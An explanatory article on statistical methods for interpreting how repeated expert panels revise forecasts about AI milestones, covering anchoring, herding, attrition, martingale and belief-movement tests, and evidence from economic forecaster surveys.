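# How expert panels on AI change their answers over time: anchoring, herding and attrition

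## What is a repeated expert panel, and why can its average move when no one has learned anything?

A repeated expert panel is a fixed list of people whom researchers ask for forecasts more than once. Each round of questions is a wave. Economists have used such panels since the 1960s to follow expectations about growth and inflation, and several projects now use them for artificial intelligence, asking when machines will reach some ability or how large their effects will be. The organisers combine the answers from each wave into an aggregate forecast, usually a mean or a median. That figure may move because the experts have changed their minds, but it can also move for other reasons, which a very small panel is enough to show.

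Suppose five people each estimate the percent chance that AI passes some milestone by 2035. Their mean estimate is 30 in the first wave and 35 a year later. The table gives three invented histories that all end at 35.

| Panelist | First wave | Second wave, after new evidence | Second wave, after imitation | Second wave, after a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 15 | 25 | no answer |
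| Ben | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Carla | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Dev | 40 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Eva | 50 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 30 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

In the new-evidence history, an impressive AI system came out during the year, and all five panellists raised their forecasts by five points. In the imitation history, nothing relevant happened, but the organisers had told everyone the first mean, and Ana and Ben, who were well below it, moved up. In the departure history, Ana changed jobs and stopped answering, and the other four repeated their old numbers exactly. Someone who sees only the two means cannot tell these histories apart.

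Individual answers can partly explain why the average moved. A revision is the difference between one person's forecasts of the same event in two waves. After Ana's departure, every revision is zero, so the whole rise is a composition effect, meaning that it comes from a change in who answered. A matched sample, which includes only respondents who answered the same question in both waves, reveals this because the remaining four had a mean of 35 in both. But it doesn't separate evidence from imitation. People revised their forecasts in both of those histories, and Ana and Ben might truthfully say that the others had made them think again.

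Panelists can imitate each other without changing the mean. If five people give answers from 10 to 50 with a mean of 30, and each moves halfway toward 30, the answers then run from 20 to 40 but the mean is still 30. The mean changes when the shifts in one direction outweigh those in the other. This can easily happen with forecasts of dates, because a few people may name years very far off. If five forecasts are 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2100, their mean is about 2047. If the last person switches to 2060 only out of embarrassment, the mean drops to about 2039, while the median stays at 2035.

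### Three designs and their origins

How open a project is to these effects depends on how it asks its questions. A Delphi study is an anonymous survey in rounds (the Delphi word for waves) in which panelists see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The method grew out of military research at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates the feedback between rounds to his work with Olaf Helmer in 1953. The original assignment, quoted in Skulmoski et al. (2007), asked experts to take the view of a Soviet planner, choose targets in American industry, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts began with figures between 50 and 5,000 and ended between 167 and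 360, which means the highest answer went from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes Delphi as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group. In the usual procedure, described in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), panelists answer and give reasons, receive a summary showing their own earlier answers beside the group's, and then confirm or revise their answers. Published studies run from two to seven rounds, mostly at the lower end. When panelists answer again, they can therefore see both their own earlier answer and the group's, and either may influence the new one.

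A panel without feedback surveys the same people at intervals but does not show them the group's answers as part of the procedure. The main example here is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly panel of economic forecasters that the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started in the fourth quarter of 1968. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, and its *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page lists surveys through the third quarter of 2026. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, put the average American panel since the takeover at about 40 people and the European one at a little under 60. Each respondent has an identification number, so researchers can follow one forecaster for years. In the American survey, a forecaster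 can make up to eight successive forecasts of a single year's inflation.

Panelists surveyed "without feedback" can still see the group's earlier answers, though. Croushore and Stark (2019) give an example in *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* in which the staff published the results three days after the deadline. A forecaster can look up last quarter's consensus before answering. Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, can also compare their forecasts with other people's once the results are out, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

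A repeated cross-section is a survey that researchers run several times with new respondents each time, so it is not strictly a panel. The best-known AI series has this form. It began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, got replies from 352 of the 1,634 machine learning authors they contacted, and it continued in 2022 and 2023. New respondents have no earlier answers to anchor on, and there are no panelists to lose. But there are also no individual revisions to examine, and each new sample can introduce a composition effect, where the average moves because different people are answering. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, though Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that this change had no notable effect on opinion. To learn whether particular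 people have changed their answers, researchers have to survey them again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this with some of the 2016 respondents.

### Belief, answer and error

A panelist's answer can change while her belief stays the same. A belief about the future is usually a spread of probabilities over many outcomes, but panelists are asked for only one number, or a few. Clements and his co-authors point out that a forecaster's single figure may be the mean of that spread, its median, its mode (the most likely value), or something else. When the European Central Bank asked its panelists which they reported, most at first said the mean, but in later years more of them named the median or the mode. Suppose a panelist thinks a milestone is most likely to be reached in 2032, but allows for long delays, so her median is 2040. She can honestly report either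 year. If she gives the median in one wave and the mode in the next, her forecast moves eight years earlier even though her belief has not changed.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. The AI researcher surveys asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents received a set of years and stated a probability for each, while others received a set of probabilities and named a year for each. A perfectly consistent person's answers would fall on the same probability curve either way. In the 2023 survey, the respondents who named years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) 17 years away, while those who stated probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups were random subsets of the same respondents, so different beliefs about AI are a poor explanation for the gap.

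Panelists may also have reasons to give answers that differ slightly from what they believe. Murphy and colleagues warn that participants can use a survey to express a preference, so LEAP ties part of its payments to accuracy. Croushore and Stark mention research finding that when surveys print forecasters' names, some forecasters make extreme forecasts to stand out. The SPF does not link names to forecasts in its public data.

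What remains after wording and motive is random error: a misread question, a rounded figure, a hurried afternoon. Put the same question to the same person a day later, with no news in between, and the number may well be different. In short:

*answer = belief + systematic gap + random error*

The systematic gap cancels out when two waves are compared, if wording and motives stay the same. Random error does not cancel out, but its effect on the mean shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose each of the five answers in the invented panel carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The change in the mean between two waves then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/5), or about 6.3 points, so random error alone could explain the rise from 30 to 35. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two waves answered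 by the same 264 LEAP participants, for whom the same assumption gives about 0.9 points. A larger panel reduces only the effect of independent errors, so it does not help when a confusing question misleads everyone in the same direction.

Random error can also make panelists appear to move toward the group. Someone whose first answer was extreme partly by chance will tend to give a more moderate one next time.

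### Anchoring and the firm view

On a panel, anchoring means giving one's earlier answer more weight than the evidence warrants. Suppose the mean answer is 30, the year's evidence justifies a mean of 40, and each panelist moves only halfway from their old answer to the one the evidence justifies. The mean would rise to 35. With no further news, it would rise to 37.5 in the next wave and 38.75 in the one after. Readers would see experts growing steadily more confident over those two later waves, even though no new evidence had appeared.

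The word "anchoring" comes from a different finding. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had subjects watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number, say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

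A number from a wheel carries no information about Africa, so any influence it has is a mistake. But a panelist's own forecast from last year reflects the knowledge and thought that went into it, so it deserves some weight, perhaps a lot. This makes anchoring hard to identify, because a panelist with a well-founded view who has examined the new evidence and found it weak will also give nearly the same number as before. In Dalkey's experiments, students estimated almanac-type facts, and those who kept their answers after seeing the group's had tended to be closer to the truth in the first place. Showing that a panelist is anchored requires some independent idea of how far the forecast should have moved.

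### Herding and learning

Herding means moving one's answer toward the group's for reasons other than the information in the group's answer. A panelist may do this to avoid looking foolish. Khodyakov and colleagues also warn that extra Delphi rounds can produce a forced consensus, in which dissenters give way just to finish the exercise.

But the group's answer does carry information. Dalkey argues that, wherever the truth lies, about half the panel is on the far side of the median from it, and the median is closer to the truth than any of those panelists' estimates. So a panelist with no special reason to trust her own estimate will, more often than not, do at least as well by adopting the median. If she moves toward the group for this reason, she is learning. Ana's step from 10 to 25 would look the same, though, whether she took it out of respect for the others' knowledge or out of discomfort.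 Dalkey found that the "pull of the median" on his students was much stronger than the pull of the true answer, which suggests that much of the movement did not come from a better grasp of the facts.

Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers between waves, whatever its cause. Learning, herding and departures can all produce it, so convergence alone doesn't show herding. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that the spread narrowed with every round in most of RAND's Delphi exercises. In the invented panel, the distance between the lowest and highest answers falls from 40 points to 25 when Ana and Ben imitate, and to 30 when Ana merely leaves.

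### Attrition and random absence

Attrition is the loss of panelists between waves. It pushes the aggregate in a particular direction only when it is selective, meaning that those who leave hold different views from those who stay. If the one person who dropped out of the five had been chosen at random, the mean of the remaining four could have been 35, 32.5, 30, 27.5 or 25, each equally likely. These possible means average to the original 30, so random attrition makes the result less steady but does not bias it. Its effects mostly cancel in a large panel, but selective attrition can still shift the aggregate however many panelists there are.

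In real panels, it can be hard even to count who stayed. SPF forecasters join, leave, skip a quarter, or fill in only part of the form. Clements and colleagues note that when a forecaster changes employer, the identification number sometimes follows the person and sometimes stays with the firm, so "the same panelist" in two waves can be two people. In a Delphi study, attrition may also be hard to separate from herding, because a dissenter who is tired of disagreeing can give in or stop replying, and either makes the panel look more united. Organisers can at least compare the earlier answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. If the answers are similar, random absence becomes more plausible, but a panelist may have changed her mind after her last answer and left for that reason, which her earlier answers would not show.

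## How far should a well-reasoned forecast move between two waves?

Calling a panelist anchored implies that she should have moved further. One could support that claim by working out the right forecast from the year's evidence, but on most questions about AI this would only add another disputed opinion. Probability theory offers a weaker test that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the news. It restricts only the pattern of a rational person's revisions over time, without determining which forecast is right.

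### Why a rational forecaster cannot expect to drift

Suppose a panelist gives a milestone a 30% chance of happening by 2035 and thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's AI systems will pass a certain hard test. If they pass, she will raise her forecast to 45%, and if they fail, she will lower it to 20%. Weighted by their chances, her possible future answers average 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30, which is her answer today. If they averaged 38, she would already have grounds for saying 38. A rational person's probability for a fixed event is what mathematicians call a martingale, meaning that its expected future value, given everything she knows now, equals its present value.

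This concerns the average change, and the direction can still be easy to predict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2023 essay on how worry about AI should develop, imagines someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise. But it can rise by only one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99, so the expected change is zero.

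Another of his examples, which comes from the researcher Katja Grace, is closer to the case of AI. A traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her. Her chance of dying is therefore 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. Most likely she will see no sign, and her estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe can likewise expect to become more worried before becoming less worried.

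The larger such a rise is, though, the lower the maximum probability a panelist should give it. If a panelist at 5% thinks there is a chance *q* that she will later be at 10% or more, her expected future forecast is at least 10*q* percent. That cannot exceed 5%, so *q* is at most one half. By the same arithmetic, as Carlsmith points out, nobody should think there is more than a 10% chance that her own probability will grow tenfold.

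### Revisions that predict revisions

If a person's expected change is zero given everything she already knows, it is also zero given her last revision. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tests this by checking whether a forecaster's revisions to successive forecasts of the same event correlate with her earlier revisions. In the earlier example of anchoring, the panel's mean rose by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, so anyone who saw the first rise could have guessed the direction of the next two changes. Nordhaus calls this a test of weak efficiency because it checks only whether forecasters used the information in their own past forecasts. In 50 of his 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, he found the positive correlation that slow adjustment produces.

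The test needs many revisions. Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. If a panel has answered an AI question in only two waves, each person has one revision and no other revision to correlate it with. Clements (1997) showed in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* that pooling forecasts of different events makes the test more powerful when there are few forecasts of each. An AI panel with many questions could pool its forecasts in the same way.

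It also matters whether the revisions are those of individual members or of the panel mean, because the mean can look sticky even when no member is. Suppose half a panel reads an important report in March and the other half reads it in June, and everyone revises upward fully on the day of reading. The mean rises in both months, which looks like a slow response to the report.

### How much movement is too much?

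A second test uses the size of the revisions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational person's expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

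The proof is short. If a forecast goes from *p* to *r*, a little algebra gives

*movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − r)*

The forecaster knows *p* in advance, and by the martingale property *r* averages to *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

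Now take a panelist whose forecasts over four waves are 30%, 50%, 35% and 55%.

| Wave | Forecast | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | | 0.2100 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.0400 | 0.2475 |

Her three changes of mind give a movement of 0.1025, and her uncertainty has gone up by 0.0375 instead of down. The rule holds only on average, so this doesn't show that she is irrational. A rational person might have seen a striking demonstration, then learned that it didn't replicate, then seen a better one. Augenblick and Rabin derive a limit for single paths. For someone who starts at 30%, it implies that total movement should exceed about 2.5, far more than hers, no more than one time in twenty.

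With many paths, good and bad luck in the news tend to cancel, so a persistent excess of movement is hard to attribute to chance. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before relying on the usual statistical test, which here means about 30 paths like this one. But 30 panelists answering one question may all be reacting to the same three announcements, so their paths are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30, and paths from 30 unrelated questions would be much more informative. For this reason, Augenblick and Rabin allow for correlation within each event as well as within each person.

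Their largest set of human forecasts came from 3,408 volunteers, who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty warranted. The same people seem to move too much consistently. Among those who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

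Nordhaus found forecasts that adjusted too gradually, while these volunteers moved too much. The strength of the news may explain part of the difference. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If AI experts are similar, the same panel could overreact to minor product releases and underreact to a real breakthrough, so a reader cannot assume that its forecasts always move too little.

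### What waiting does to a date

Many AI surveys ask for a date instead of a probability, and a date can move just because time has passed. Suppose a forecaster believes that a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Her median wait is then about 13.5 years. If the milestone doesn't arrive and she keeps her 5% estimate, her answers look like this:

| Asked at the start of | Median date | Years remaining | Chance by the end of 2040 |
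|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | mid-2039 | 13.5 | 54% |
| 2027 | mid-2040 | 13.5 | 51% |
| 2031 | mid-2044 | 13.5 | 40% |
| 2036 | mid-2049 | 13.5 | 23% |

The column of years remaining shows that the forecaster's view of the technology has stayed the same, though someone who follows only the median date will think she becomes a year more pessimistic every year. The steady fall in the last column does not violate the martingale property, because each year there was a 5% chance that the figure would jump to 100%.

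A shift of one year per year is the benchmark only when the event has a constant, known rate. Pruss (2023) retells a puzzle by the philosopher Alan Hájek about a cable technician who will come some time between 8 am and 4 pm. If every minute is equally likely, the median arrival time, judged at 8 am, is noon. If the technician has not come by 10 am, the median becomes 1 pm, so two hours of waiting have moved it by one hour.

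When forecasters are unsure of the yearly chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), their median date for it can move more than a year later with each year that passes without it. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a model by Tom Davidson in which each year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and is very unsure of that figure should lower it to 1 in 200 after a century of failures, while one who holds it more firmly should lower it only to 1 in 110. It follows from the model that each year without AGI moves the median date two years later for the very unsure forecaster and barely more than one year later for the firmer one.

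In all these cases, if a forecaster gave a chance *q* to arrival in the past year and nothing arrived, her new median is the date by which her old forecast reached a probability of (1 + *q*)/2. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For one person with exactly that forecast, *q* is about 2% a year. After an uneventful year, her median moves to the point where her old forecast reached 51%, roughly half a year after 2050. If she says 2050 again, she now expects AI to progress very slightly faster than she did before.

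How much a forecast appears to move depends on whether it is measured by its date or by the years remaining. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, gives forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI as 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, and as December 2030 in January 2026. The date stayed the same for two years and then moved about three and a half years later, while the years remaining fell from about 4.5 to 2.5 and then rose to 4.9, if "2027" is taken as the middle of that year. The change during 2025 is far larger than a year passing without AGI would explain, and he said at the time that things were going somewhat slower than expected. Over the whole three years, though, his date moved about as much as it would have if the chance of AGI arriving had been the same each year. A constant yearly chance would explain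 only about three of the fourteen years by which one group of AI researchers, asked in 2016 and again in 2019, moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

Most AI panels publish medians, which can drift later on average even when the forecasts are well reasoned, because the martingale property covers probabilities and means but not medians. If a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the mean date has a 95% chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving about 19 years earlier, when the milestone arrives, so its average change is zero. The median also moves one year later if the milestone doesn't arrive, but only about 13 years earlier if it does, so on average it moves about 0.3 years later each year.

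### Near deadlines and distant ones

The movement rule also gives a rough idea of how large revisions should be. A forecast of 30% has an uncertainty of 0.21, which must fall to zero by the time the answer is known. The expected total movement is therefore 0.21 whether the deadline is in 2027 or in 2100. If a panel answers monthly from the end of 2026 and the evidence arrives evenly, the typical monthly revision on a question about the end of 2027 is √(0.21/12), or about 13 points. On a question about the end of 2100, it is about 1.5 points.

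Evidence may not arrive evenly. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* applies similar reasoning to the chance that humanity does not survive AI. Someone who starts at 50% and moves in steps of one point needs 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. If all the evidence arrives steadily over ten years, that makes four or five steps a week. A commenter, Lawrence, objected that the danger might be a sudden event without warning, in which case the forecast would typically change by only about a tenth of a point a week until the disaster. The two agreed that the answer depends on the model, though Kwa thinks it is rarely realistic to expect no earlier clues at all.

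But even when an event would come without warning, a near-term forecast should fall as the deadline approaches. Suppose that at the start of 2027, a milestone that could arrive at any time has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of the year. If it hasn't arrived by the middle of the year, the chance should have fallen to about 16%, and with a month to go it should be about 3%. A panelist who still says 30% in the middle of the year must think the milestone has become about twice as likely to arrive in any given month, and she ought to be able to say why. On the 2100 question, a whole year without the event lowers a 30% forecast only to 29.7%, so she can reasonably repeat her old number. A near-term forecast can reasonably stay the same only if the question depends on a single scheduled announcement, and then only until the day of the announcement.

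Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar rule for forecasts of a quantity. The expected squared movement of a person's mean forecast equals the expected fall in the variance of her distribution. Without some knowledge of that variance, any sequence of means could be rational, so a panel that collects only single best guesses cannot use this rule to test whether its members' updates are rational.

LEAP asked its panelists for probability distributions over AI's impact in 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' averaged distribution has a variance of roughly 1.3. If that variance fell steadily to zero by 2040, nine months would remove about a twentieth of it, and a well-reasoned forecast would typically move by about a quarter of a level. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, 15% raised their ratings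 by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. The calculation is crude, and those months may have brought unusually important news. Still, large moves in both directions look more like reconsideration or random error than anchoring.

### Where the tests fail

Some bad forecasting passes both tests. A panelist who reads nothing about AI and always says 30% has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two match. If such milestones happen 30% of the time, her record will still look fine once the outcomes are known. The movement test also misses errors in updates that start at 50%, where the factor (2*p* − 1) is zero, so someone who goes from 50% to 75% every time would pass it.

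Good forecasting can also fail the test if an analyst uses only questions that are still open. In the table of waiting times, the chance of arrival by 2040 fell every year, and a run of revisions in the same direction looks like stickiness. The upward jumps that balance those falls occur only when a milestone arrives, and panels normally stop asking about it then. Augenblick and Rabin deal with this by adding the actual outcome to the end of each forecaster's series, but for most questions about 2040 or 2100 the outcome isn't known yet.

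Having few waves does not bias the movement test, because two small changes between waves show up as one larger one. It does mean less data, and Nordhaus's test needs at least three answers from the same person about the same event. Rounding has small and erratic effects in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations. Rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by between −1% and +5%, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by about 9% in the one case they give. Rounding distorts slow-moving forecasts more. A panelist who rounds to the nearest 5% could repeat 30% on the 2100 question for about seven years and then drop to 25% all at once, which would make her look anchored at first and then jumpy.

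Random error is a bigger problem, because it looks like excess movement. If each answer contains an independent error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to the expected movement without reducing uncertainty any faster. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that adds 0.02 per step, or 0.06 over the path from 30% to 55%, which is more than half of that path's total movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a forecaster whose true belief is 50%, errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain the excess movement among their volunteers, which they consider implausible. Errors that large are less obviously implausible for a loosely worded question about AI in 2050.

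The same errors have the opposite effect on Nordhaus's test. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the movement test to the beliefs of AI agents, points out that consecutive changes share one error with opposite signs. If a panelist misreads the question in the second wave and answers 10 points too high, her forecast rises by 10 points and then falls by 10. Enough of these reversals can hide a real tendency to adjust too slowly. A panel could measure these errors by asking the same people some questions twice within a few days, when there has been no news, and then subtract the movement it finds.

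## Do panelists stick to their earlier forecasts?

Economists can look for anchoring in more than fifty years of quarterly forecasts. Over the whole record, the average forecast of US inflation moved too slowly, though most of the evidence for this comes from the 1970s. On many other economic questions, the average also moved too slowly, while individual forecasters moved too far. Measuring what share of the distance to a new belief a forecast covers helps show how both can happen in one panel.

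### The partial-adjustment model

The simplest model of a sticky forecast is

*new answer = old answer + k × (current belief − old answer)*

The current belief is the answer the panelist would give with today's evidence if she had never answered before. *k* is the share of the gap between her old answer and her current belief that she closes in one wave. If *k* is 0, she repeats her old answer. If it is 1, she reports her current belief, and if it is above 1, she overshoots it. The table shows an invented panelist with a *k* of 0.5 who is estimating the chance that AI passes some milestone by 2035.

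| Wave | News since the last wave | Current belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | An AI system passes a hard test | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | The result turns out to be slightly overstated | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | None | 36% | 34.5% |
| 5 | None | 36% | 35.25% |

In the third wave her belief falls by four points, but her answer rises by three, because she is still catching up with the earlier news. Someone who saw only her answers would think the latest news was encouraging, when all of it was discouraging. Each of her revisions equals half of the previous revision plus half of the latest change in her belief. In general, a share 1 − *k* of each revision carries over into the next, which Nordhaus's test of successive revisions detects.

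A panel's mean can adjust in this way even if no member moves halfway, as in the earlier example where half the panel read a report in March and the other half read it in June. If half of the members who haven't yet seen the evidence see it in each wave and adjust fully, the mean closes half of the remaining gap each time. Researchers need the individual answers to tell whether everyone is moving slowly or some people haven't moved yet.

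### Estimating k from forecast errors

Nobody can observe the current belief in a real panel, so the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) used what happened afterwards. They took the average forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and estimated the coefficient β in

*outcome − new forecast = constant + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error*

The two forecasts are of the same quantity, made one quarter apart. If the average forecast reflects all the evidence, β is zero, because the panel's latest revision doesn't help predict its error. A positive β means that when the panel raises its forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still, so the panel didn't move far enough. A negative β means that it moved too far.

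In the partial-adjustment model, the panel closes a share *k* of the gap and leaves 1 − *k*. The remaining gap is therefore (1 − *k*)/*k* times as large as the revision, which gives

*β = (1 − k)/k, or k = 1/(1 + β)*

The panelist in the table moved by 10 points in the second wave and still had 10 to go, so her β is 1.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.2 for US inflation. When the panel raised its forecast of inflation over the coming year by 0.5 points, inflation turned out, on average, 0.6 points above the new forecast. The panel moved by 0.5 points when 1.1 would have been right, so its *k* was about 0.45. At that rate, 55% of a gap is left after one quarter and 9% after a year. Across 13 economic variables, the average β was close to 0.7, which implies a *k* of 0.59. β was significantly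 positive for eight of them.

An AI panel can run this regression only on questions whose outcomes are already known. For forecasts about 2040, it could estimate *k* from how much each revision carries over into the next, if panelists have answered the same question several times.

### A sticky average made of rational people

A panel's average forecast can be slow to change even if every member handles the evidence perfectly, as long as the members have different evidence, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko did not conclude that the forecasters were irrational.

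Suppose a panel knows that inflation will be either 1% or 3%, with equal chances, so everyone starts by forecasting 2%. Each member then receives a private clue that is equally likely to be one point too high or too low. A member whose clue is 4% can work out that inflation will be 3%, and one whose clue is 0% can work out that it will be 1%. A clue of 2% fits both possibilities equally well, so a member who gets it should keep forecasting 2%.

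If inflation is heading for 3%, about half the panel will see 4% and forecast 3%, while the other half will see 2% and stay at 2%. The average forecast rises from 2% to 2.5%, still half a point below the outcome. If inflation is heading for 1%, the same thing happens in the other direction. An analyst who looks at the averages will find a β of 1 and a *k* of 0.5, although nobody has made a mistake. The people who revise are right, and those who don't are as likely to be a point too high as a point too low, so none of them could improve their forecasts by examining their own revisions. They would need to combine their clues to find the answer, because nobody has all of them.

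Clements (2022), in *Individual forecaster perceptions of the persistence of shocks to GDP*, warns against using averages to test whether people form their expectations rationally. AI experts also have private information. One may have used an unreleased system, while another may know how many chips a lab has ordered. If an AI panel's average forecast changes slowly, that is therefore weak evidence that any particular expert is sticking to an earlier forecast.

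Publishing the results offers a way to check whether panelists stick to their forecasts because of private clues or a personal reluctance to change. Stickiness that comes from private clues should shrink once panelists have seen the group's average, while reluctance would remain. In the inflation example, anyone who saw that the average had risen to 2.5% could deduce that inflation would be 3%, and would forecast that in the next wave. Real averages are much harder to interpret, so the correction would rarely be complete.

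### Individuals who overshoot

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on averages and on individual forecasters, using 22 series of forecasts. Some came from the SPF and others from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 40 large financial institutions that discloses forecasters' names. For the averages, β was positive in 17 of the 22 series. For individuals it was negative in 14, and significantly negative in eight. These are some of the estimates from the SPF:

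| Forecast of | β for the average | β for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

Individuals who raised their forecasts of nominal GDP growth tended to raise them too far, but when the average forecast rose, it tended to still be too low. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, both individual forecasts and the average moved too little. For inflation, where the average seems slowest to adjust, the estimated individual over- or underreaction is small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters who respond rationally to private information would produce roughly this combination of a slow average and little or no individual bias.

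Bordalo and colleagues propose an explanation for the more common pattern: people see different news and each overreact to their own. They estimate that forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than a rational person would. In the inflation example, the people with a clue of 4% would go to 3.5% instead of 3%. The average would rise to 2.75%, which is still too low. The regression would give a β of one third for the average and minus one third for individuals, so the panel would appear to underreact to news even though its members overreact.

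Random error alone could produce negative individual coefficients. If a forecaster types too high a number, her revision rises and the outcome falls short of her forecast, which looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues therefore compared people's revisions for one quarter with their errors for a different quarter, and still found a negative relationship. They also considered whether forecasters smooth their published numbers to avoid large changes. Smoothing should make people underreact when they forecast the current quarter, but individuals mostly overreacted in those forecasts too.

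Lasting differences between people bias the estimates in the opposite direction, toward underreaction. An optimist about growth keeps getting disappointing news and lowers her forecast, but it still ends up above the outcome, so she appears to underreact. Once Bordalo and colleagues allowed for such differences, the individual coefficient was negative in 16 of the 22 series.

The economist Jeff Fuhrer reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined individual answers from the SPF, the European Central Bank's panel and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and found that respondents significantly underreact to new information. He suggests that they anchor their expectations to a long-run average or some other salient number. Two analyses of the same American panel disagree about the direction of the error, so there is no standard value of *k* to apply to an individual AI expert.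 There is more evidence that the average forecast adjusts slowly, but that finding may depend heavily on one unusual decade.

### What happened in the 1970s

In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes a 2025 study with Roman Frydman that re-examined the inflation forecasts by splitting the record into three periods. In the 1970s, β was 1.12 (*k* = 0.47), but there were so few observations that it narrowly missed statistical significance. From 1980 to 2019, 160 quarters in which inflation was mostly low and stable, β was 0.07 (*k* = 0.93). Even the upper end of the usual margin of error for β in that period implies a *k* of about 0.74, well above the figure for the whole record. β was positive again in 2020 and 2021, but those two years supply only eight observations.

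Frydman and Tabor also used a statistical procedure to estimate the dates of any changes from the data, so their own choice of periods could not determine the result. With this procedure, β was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974.

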